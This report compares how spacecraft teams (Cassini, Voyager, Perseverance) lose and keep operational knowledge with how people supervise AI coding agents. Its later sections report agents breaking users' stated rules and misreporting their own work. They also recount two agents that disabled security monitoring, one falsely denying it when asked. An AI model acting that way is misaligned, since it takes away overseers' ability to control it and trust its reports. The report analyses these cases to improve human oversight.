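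The engineers called some anomalies "lifetime issues", meaning problems that arise because a spacecraft has been flying for so long. Cohn describes recognising one as a kind of "unforgetting" of something the team should have known all along but never did.

The drag on one of Cassini's reaction wheels was a lifetime issue. The manufacturer had guaranteed the wheels for a certain number of turns, as long as they stayed below a maximum speed. When one wheel began to need more force than expected, the team consulted the manufacturer and outside specialists. They concluded that the wheel had probably spent too long turning very slowly, which let the lubricant clump around its bearings. Nobody had tested for this before launch, but the team knew about the slow speeds because it had routinely commanded them for years.

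Other problems on long missions come from rare events. In December 2010, Cassini went into safe mode after receiving a file that included a software update. Engineers feared that someone had introduced an error into the update, but they found that a cosmic ray had changed a single bit from zero to one while the file was in transit. Resending the file fixed the problem.

Rare onboard behaviours tend to appear for the first time late in a mission. If something has a one in 5,000 chance of happening on any given day, the chance that it will have happened at least once is 2 percent after 100 days and 63 percent after 5,000 days, a milestone that Cassini reached. A team can easily see its first case of a rare behaviour after the people who designed the onboard response have left.

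The team also lost some of its knowledge because of the discovery about the wheels. The engineers planned wheel speeds with a ground tool, which they now set to avoid very low speeds as well as high ones. It became so slow that they left it running overnight, and it produced solutions they did not recognise. People who had used it for years could no longer anticipate which scientific observations they would have to cut to protect the wheels. They wrote advice for the scientists but called it "guidelines", because "rules" would have implied that the tool was predictable. Eventually a planning meeting passed with no lost observations. Nobody was sure why, since Cassini's orbit had changed and the scientists had also become more cooperative.

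### Tools that outlast their authors

Cassini's teams also depended on hundreds of small programs that engineers had written over the years to connect the official tools or save time. Most had no documentation, and the mission classed them as software it could live without. The engineer in charge of the ground system tested this assumption by moving a single file, then asking at a meeting whose work the move had affected, and everyone raised a hand. She called this "making them say 'ow'", and used it because managers noticed ageing hardware much more readily than ageing software. She was about to retire, and the mission did not plan to fill her post.

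Cohn gives another example in a chapter of *Media Infrastructures and the Politics of Digital Time* (edited by Volmar and Stine, 2021). A developer who had worked on Cassini in the 1990s came back to repair a program that had stopped working after its author left. He had to infer from the code what the author had been trying to do. He enjoyed this "detective work", but it takes time that a team may not have during an emergency.

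Another engineer joined the mission straight from university, where he had not learned Unix, the operating system the team used. While running a small test, he accidentally changed an operational file that he should not have been able to edit. Experienced colleagues told him they had not known this was possible. They traced the problem to a flaw in an old file, which they could not really fix but now knew to watch for. Their routine work had not exposed the flaw, much as routine flying does not expose gaps in airline pilots' understanding.

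Career incentives made the problem worse. A navigator with a doctorate told Cohn that writing good code could harm him, because colleagues might start to treat him as "the code guy" and stop asking him to design manoeuvres. If many engineers think this way, few will want to become the expert on an old program.

### Voyager's failures from 2022 to 2024

The Voyager team has faced the same problems on spacecraft launched in 1977. Three failures show what the team could draw on.

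In May 2022, Voyager 1's attitude control system, which keeps its antenna pointed at Earth, was sending data that matched no state it could be in. JPL's *Engineers Investigating NASA’s Voyager 1 Telemetry Data* (2022) explains why the team thought the system was still working. The radio signal had not weakened, so the antenna was probably pointing the right way. The spacecraft was also carrying out commands, and fault protection had not reacted.

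Voyager 1's engineers searched through decades-old manuals, according to ScienceAlert. By late August 2022 they had found that the attitude control system was sending its data through an onboard computer that had stopped working years earlier and was corrupting them. JPL's *Engineers Solve Data Glitch on NASA's Voyager 1* (2022) reports that the team chose a low-risk remedy, commanding the system to use the correct computer again. The team already knew that the failed computer was dead, but had to discover that the data were going there. It suspected that another computer had issued a faulty command, and planned to check by reading out the attitude control system's whole memory. JPL's two announcements mention neither retired staff nor a testbed, so it is unclear how much the team relied on either.

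The failure on Voyager 2 in July 2023 was easier to explain. Engineers knew they had sent a series of commands that mistakenly turned the antenna two degrees away from Earth. They also knew that the spacecraft would automatically realign its antenna in mid-October, so they could have waited. On 1 August, NASA reported that several antennas together had picked up the spacecraft's carrier signal, which was too faint to yield data but confirmed that Voyager 2 was still operating.

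The team decided to try a correction before October. An antenna in Canberra sent a powerful signal commanding the spacecraft to turn back towards Earth. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) notes that controllers had to wait 37 hours to learn whether it had worked. Data began arriving again on 4 August. The team needed accurate knowledge of one automatic behaviour more than it needed a diagnosis, because that behaviour made a failed attempt much less dangerous.

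Voyager 1's next failure required a much deeper understanding of its software. In November 2023 it stopped sending usable data, although its carrier signal continued. The problem was in the flight data subsystem, the computer that packages science and engineering data for transmission. NASA said the team had to consult documents by engineers who had not anticipated such problems, and that working out how each new command would affect the spacecraft took time.

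In March 2024, the team sent a command meant to make the computer try different parts of its software. The reply contained a copy of the computer's entire memory. Engineers compared it with a copy from before the failure and found that about 3 percent of the memory was corrupted, probably because a chip had failed. They could not repair the chip, and no other part of the memory had enough room for all the lost code. They divided the code into pieces, stored them in different places and changed the references between them so they would still work together. Engineering data returned in April, and all four working science instruments were sending data again by June.

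The earlier memory copy recorded the software actually on the spacecraft, including decades of changes, so the engineers could locate the damage without relying on anyone's recollection. To move the code safely, they still had to understand what each piece did and which other pieces referred to it.

That experience may help with the data failure of November 2026, which *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) reported as still unresolved on 30 November. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, compared it with the 2023 failure. The resemblance gives the team a good place to start, but the same symptom can have different causes.

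### What operators learn from years of flying

Operations teams also gain knowledge after launch. Years of telemetry can show them things the designers could not have known, such as how slow speeds affected Cassini's reaction wheels. In 2017, when Voyager 1's team needed a substitute for the main thrusters, it learned that another set still worked after 37 years without use.

Engineers used this kind of knowledge on Voyager 2 in the summer of 2026, when they had to reduce its power use without freezing the propellant that its thrusters need to keep the antenna pointed at Earth. Smithsonian magazine reports that they turned off two heaters and a digital tape recorder, and turned on other devices that needed less power. The work took a year and involved almost the whole team. JPL's *NASA Engineers Help Prolong Voyager 2’s Science Mission* (2026) confirms that three science instruments can now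 run longer than expected. Scientific American's *NASA’s Voyager 2 survives daring ‘big bang’ maneuver* reports that engineers believe the change could add two years to the spacecraft's operations and plan to do the same on Voyager 1.

The team had been keeping the tape recorder on for its heat. An engineer who knew only its original purpose might have switched it off to save power, assuming this was harmless. Operators' discoveries can therefore be lost too, perhaps even more easily than knowledge of the original design if nobody adds them to the manuals.

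Perseverance's team had to update its knowledge after only a year and a half on Mars. On sol 521, the robotic arm stopped during a normal movement because a sensor reported a large force on it. Verma and colleagues explain that the arm had not touched anything. The sensor's readings had drifted since its calibration in 2019, the arm was colder than the calibration covered, and part of the arm was much warmer than the sensor. Fault protection applied its limit correctly, but the reading was wrong. The team took new measurements on Mars and recalibrated the sensor. An operator who had memorised the original force limits would have understood the software correctly and still not have expected the arm to stop.

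### Who remains on Perseverance

Perseverance's onboard planner is only a few years old, but the mission already depends on keeping the people who understand it. Hazelrig and colleagues noted in March 2025 that development and testing of the planner's flight software had ended, although Gaines, Reich, Waldram and others who had worked on it were still with the project. They joke that missions should "steal" time from such experts, who solve problems much faster than newcomers. They also warn that the mission has no backup for its systems engineers, who make the flight software, ground tools and procedures work together.

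Ordinary departures need not cause serious trouble. In the three years after landing, someone left the robotic operations team about every seven weeks, and the mission normally arranged for others to take over the work. In February 2024, JPL laid off 570 employees and contractors in one day, including nine members of this team, who left immediately without a handover.

The mission cancelled planning on the day of the layoffs, but managers found the next day that they could fill every shift for the rest of the month. Longer-term work suffered more. The group that analyses data from the robotic arm lost four people, more than a third of its staff, and at first had no time to investigate anomalies or develop tools. The sampling group also lost four, including the technical authority on the coring drill, and suspended its investigation of a fault in the testbed rover's drill. A mission can therefore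 keep its rover working every day while losing the ability to find out why something unexpected happened.

Former colleagues helped fill the gaps. One returned to the arm group within eight days, and three returned to the sampling group within two weeks. Most practised on a few shifts and had requalified for daily operations about five weeks after the layoffs, whereas a newcomer can need up to a year. The comparison is rough because it covers only a handful of people, but it suggests that a mission benefits from knowing where its former operators work and being able to borrow them.

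### How missions can preserve what they know

No one appears to have tested methods of preserving this knowledge against one another, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

**Recording reasons.** Voyager's manuals helped engineers decades after they were written. On SOHO, the person who altered a gyroscope procedure did not know that it also had to switch on an automatic restart. A note of each step's purpose might have prevented the mistake. It also helps to record when a setting will stop being valid. Perseverance's software allowed 110 milliseconds for the brakes on its wheel motors to close, a limit set for Curiosity. But Perseverance's brakes drew less current and shared control channels, so they could take longer to close, and a motor could turn further than intended in that time. If the limit had come with a list of the hardware conditions it depended on, engineers would have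 had a reason to check it before the rover reached Mars.

When experienced and new operators work together, the newcomers can ask about things that nobody thought to write down. After the safe mode of December 2010, Cassini's lead spacecraft engineer decided to put more procedures in writing and hand some leadership to a younger colleague, because she had realised that her memory might have declined. Perseverance's former staff returned quickly after the layoffs, which is good evidence that practical experience lasts but weaker evidence that a short overlap can pass it on.

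**Simulators and testbeds.** A replica lets engineers check what the documents leave out. Perseverance's team measured the brakes on the testbed rover, found that the 110-millisecond limit was too short and raised it to 250. Hazelrig and colleagues consider an accurate simulation of the flight software essential for any mission with onboard autonomy. But replicas need maintenance too. In the summer of 2024, JPL removed several wheel motors from the testbed rover for durability tests that future missions needed, which left the rover unable to drive. A replica on Earth also ages differently from the spacecraft, so it would probably not have revealed the trouble with Cassini's reaction wheels.

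Cassini's safe mode gave engineers unplanned practice at recovery. While the spacecraft was not doing science, they tested which of its reaction wheels was in worse condition and learned how to communicate better during a recovery. The lead engineer also used the event to prepare scientists for slower recoveries in future, when the team would be smaller. On Perseverance, planning with the master sequence now needs similar practice. Anyone who joined after October 2023 has learned to plan mainly with the onboard planner, but may have to use the less familiar master sequence when a problem has put the rover in safe mode.

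A team has less to remember if the spacecraft does fewer things or recovers predictably. Voyager 2's automatic realignment would have restored contact without a command from Earth. Cassini's team simplified its ground system by letting some unmaintainable software break and stay broken, so that people would stop relying on it while colleagues were still there to help them find another way to do the work. The shrinking team flew the ageing spacecraft for seven more years, until the mission's planned end in September 2017, though this does not prove that letting software break was the best policy.

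## What carries over to the supervision of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act on a person's behalf, for example by editing files, running commands or sending emails. Someone who gives an agent a long task works much like a rover team. They describe what they want, the agent chooses the steps, and they review a record of the work afterwards.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers using coding agents, then asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The researchers started from Sheridan's older description of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor monitors the machine while it runs. The developers described often instructing another agent or watching YouTube while they waited, then reviewing the finished work. Unlike spacecraft operators, who are delayed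 by distance, they could watch the agent and stop it at any moment. But delegating a task saves little time if they have to watch every step, so they also often learn what the agent did only afterwards.

### How people approve, interrupt and misjudge

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness.

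To find out how carefully people read an AI agent's permission requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, and Anthropic was using the results to justify relying on the checker by default. Even so, the test is good evidence that permission requests are a weak safeguard when people see dozens of them.

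In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so reviewing the code would not catch it. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

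People reviewing an agent's finished work can miss defects and still feel confident in it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. For example, one program that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Participants fixed 28 percent of these defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had nearly always done some extra checking, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the billing error.

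People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes usage data from Anthropic in which new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

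That strategy would make sense if they could tell when something was going wrong, but the usage data cannot show whether they interrupted at the right moments. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, experience with agents made no difference to how many defects people fixed, much as flight hours did not predict how well airline pilots explained automation surprises. Programming skill did help, with beginners fixing 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

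### Misread intentions and faults

Some surprises occur even when the agent does its task well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent for five everyday tasks, including writing and sending an email to a professor. Students were unhappy when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even if they rated the result a success. The researchers call this "delegation regret" and compare it to the automation surprises that Sarter and Woods found among pilots. The email task had the lowest trust rating, 3.1 out of 5, and the strongest demand for approval, at 4.65. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes, but students could verify the result and did not react the same way.

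Other surprises come from an agent that breaks a clear instruction. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, some of which had more than one problem:

| Problem | Share of episodes | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|
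| The agent broke a rule the developer had stated | 38% | Usually a fault, because the instruction was clear |
| The agent misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Often a wrong expectation, because the request left a gap |
| The agent misreported its own work | 23% | A fault in the record people use to check the work |

The right-hand column applies this report's distinction between faults and wrong expectations to their categories. In one case of misread intent, a developer who wanted numbered pages asked for "pagination", and the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly. The request allowed either design, so neither side had made an obvious error.

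About 90 percent of the episodes led only to extra work or lost trust. Problems became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken rules and false reports made up a growing share of them. The count leaves out surprises that developers didn't notice or that they fixed without comment.

### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which it is hard to tell a misread intention from a fault. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents doing routine engineering work inside the company took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken software that monitors for misbehaviour. One agent was told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and later treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other was copying part of a program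 and removed the monitoring so that the copy would match the original. It falsely denied this when the user asked.

In the first case, the agent seems to have misread the person's intention, since the person had presumably meant only chat messages. But Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, adds that the agent first concluded that the rule did not cover safety alerts, then reversed that conclusion. Another agent had explicitly told the second agent never to disable the monitor, so removing it was a fault, as was the false denial. The users were right to expect the monitoring to stay on.

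*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might correct a misunderstanding but would do less against a tendency to evade. OpenAI's first response did not depend on which explanation was right. It updated a separate automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and planned to shut down any work that lacked adequate monitoring.

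### The planner and the agent compared

A language-model agent gives people less to base a prediction on than Perseverance's onboard planner does:

| | Onboard planner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Permitted hours, priorities and dependencies in a fixed format | Mostly ordinary sentences, with gaps the agent has to fill |
| Limits | It schedules activities only within their permitted hours | It may break a stated rule, though separate software can block some actions |
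| Possible actions | The activities in the team's plan | Anything its tools and permissions allow |
| Repeating a decision | The same code and inputs should give the same schedule | The same inputs can lead to different actions |
| Version | Changes when the team installs new flight software | The supplier can change the model or the software around it at short notice |
| Explanation | Engineers can trace the calculation | The agent can state reasons, but they may not be the real cause |

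These are differences of degree. A company can keep using one version of a model, save everything the agent received, and rerun the agent from the same point hundreds of times. This would show how often the agent takes a certain action, and so how likely a surprise is, but unlike rerunning the planner's code, it would not explain why the agent takes that action.

The version matters because people need time to build a mental model. An operator who learned in 2023 that the planner favours early starts can still use that knowledge, but agents change much faster. When Anthropic published a comparison of its automatic checker with OpenAI's in August 2026, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results. Users may also have little to learn from except outcomes. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that people new to agents built their mental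 models from what happened, because the systems gave them few clear cues beforehand.

An agent can fluently explain why it did something, but its explanation is another output of the model, not a record of the computation that produced the action. The false reports described by Tang and colleagues and the denial in OpenAI's second case show that an agent's account can be wrong even about what it did. People can check that against the files, but the agent's account of why it acted is harder to check. Neither piece of evidence measures how often stated reasons differ from causes. But even though OpenAI knew that both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring, Zorz quotes the company as still having no "satisfying explanation" for what they did. OpenAI plans to test the models in paired situations, rerun them from the same point and examine their internal activity, so it is not relying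 on the agents' own reasoning to explain what they did.

### A Mars route proposed by Claude

In December 2025, JPL drove Perseverance along two routes proposed by Anthropic's language model Claude, covering 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Human drivers normally choose the waypoints, the fixed points that mark out a route.

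Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned the rover's routes using orbital images, data on the slope of the ground and material that JPL's engineers had gathered from years of driving. Claude built each route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands. Engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables, and made only minor changes. In one place the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, and the drivers adjusted it using ground-level images that Claude had not seen.

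The engineers could judge Claude's route without predicting what Claude would do or knowing why it had chosen that route. The waypoints were fixed by the time the commands left Earth, and the engineers could check them with a simulator they already used every day. If Claude had proposed a different route on a second attempt, they could have checked it the same way. Once the rover was moving, its own navigation software steered around obstacles between the waypoints, and the team had years of experience with that software.

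Two successful drives, described by the organisations that carried them out, cannot show how often a route planned by Claude would be unsafe. The change to the route at the sand ripples also shows why reviewers need information that the model lacked. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time. If people then plan fewer routes themselves, they may get less practice at the skill they need to check Claude's routes.

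### Which practices transfer

Checking a complete plan before anything happens carries over well to agent tasks that allow it. Claude Code's users reject plans more often than single commands, which suggests they examine plans more critically. But many agents act while they work out what to do, so there may be no complete plan to check. Having the agent check in at important milestones is a reasonable compromise, and 11 of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) preferred it.

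Supervisors of AI agents need records of past actions even more than rover teams do, and something other than the agent should produce them. Someone also has to read them. In OpenAI's first case, the monitor kept recording its findings after the agent turned off the alerts, but no one was notified.

Staged release, which was used for Perseverance's planner, should also work for AI agents. A company could let an agent read files, then edit a separate copy, and only then take actions that are hard to undo. In more than half of the responses Wu and colleagues received about what would justify more autonomy, respondents asked for limits on the agent, visible actions or a way to reverse those actions. But a good record with one version of a model is weaker evidence about the next, so the company would have to repeat some of the stages after an update.

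Anthropic has also set fallback criteria in advance. If its checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Perseverance's team could return to master sequences, a method it knew well, but Claude Code falls back on the manual approval that performed poorly in Anthropic's own test. Users may be more alert just after a block. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so this is only weak evidence that the alertness fades quickly. A stronger fallback would be for people to do the work themselves, but 12 of the 21 users in the *Hedwig* survey worried that they were losing their understanding of their own code.

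Practices that depend on fixed rules do not transfer to the language model itself, because nobody can write down its behaviour as a small state machine and compare it with a user's mental model in every case. But the permission software around an agent does have modes, and analysts could check those. For example, Claude Code's automatic mode suspends any user-written rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, and the rule applies again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who switches to manual approval to be safer could therefore find that some commands run without an approval prompt, which is the kind of mode confusion pilots experience.

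It is less clear whether people can preserve what they learn about agents. Some of the developers Park and colleagues observed wrote lessons from one task into files for the agent to read before the next. These files resemble the notes that help spacecraft teams after experienced people leave, but they are written for the agent and may not teach people anything. Agents also often break written rules.

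Researchers could also test supervisors' predictions, as Sarter and Woods did with pilots. A researcher would pause an agent partway through a task, ask the supervisor what the agent will do next and which files or accounts it will read or change, and then let it continue. Repeating the test after a model update would show how much of the supervisor's understanding still applied.
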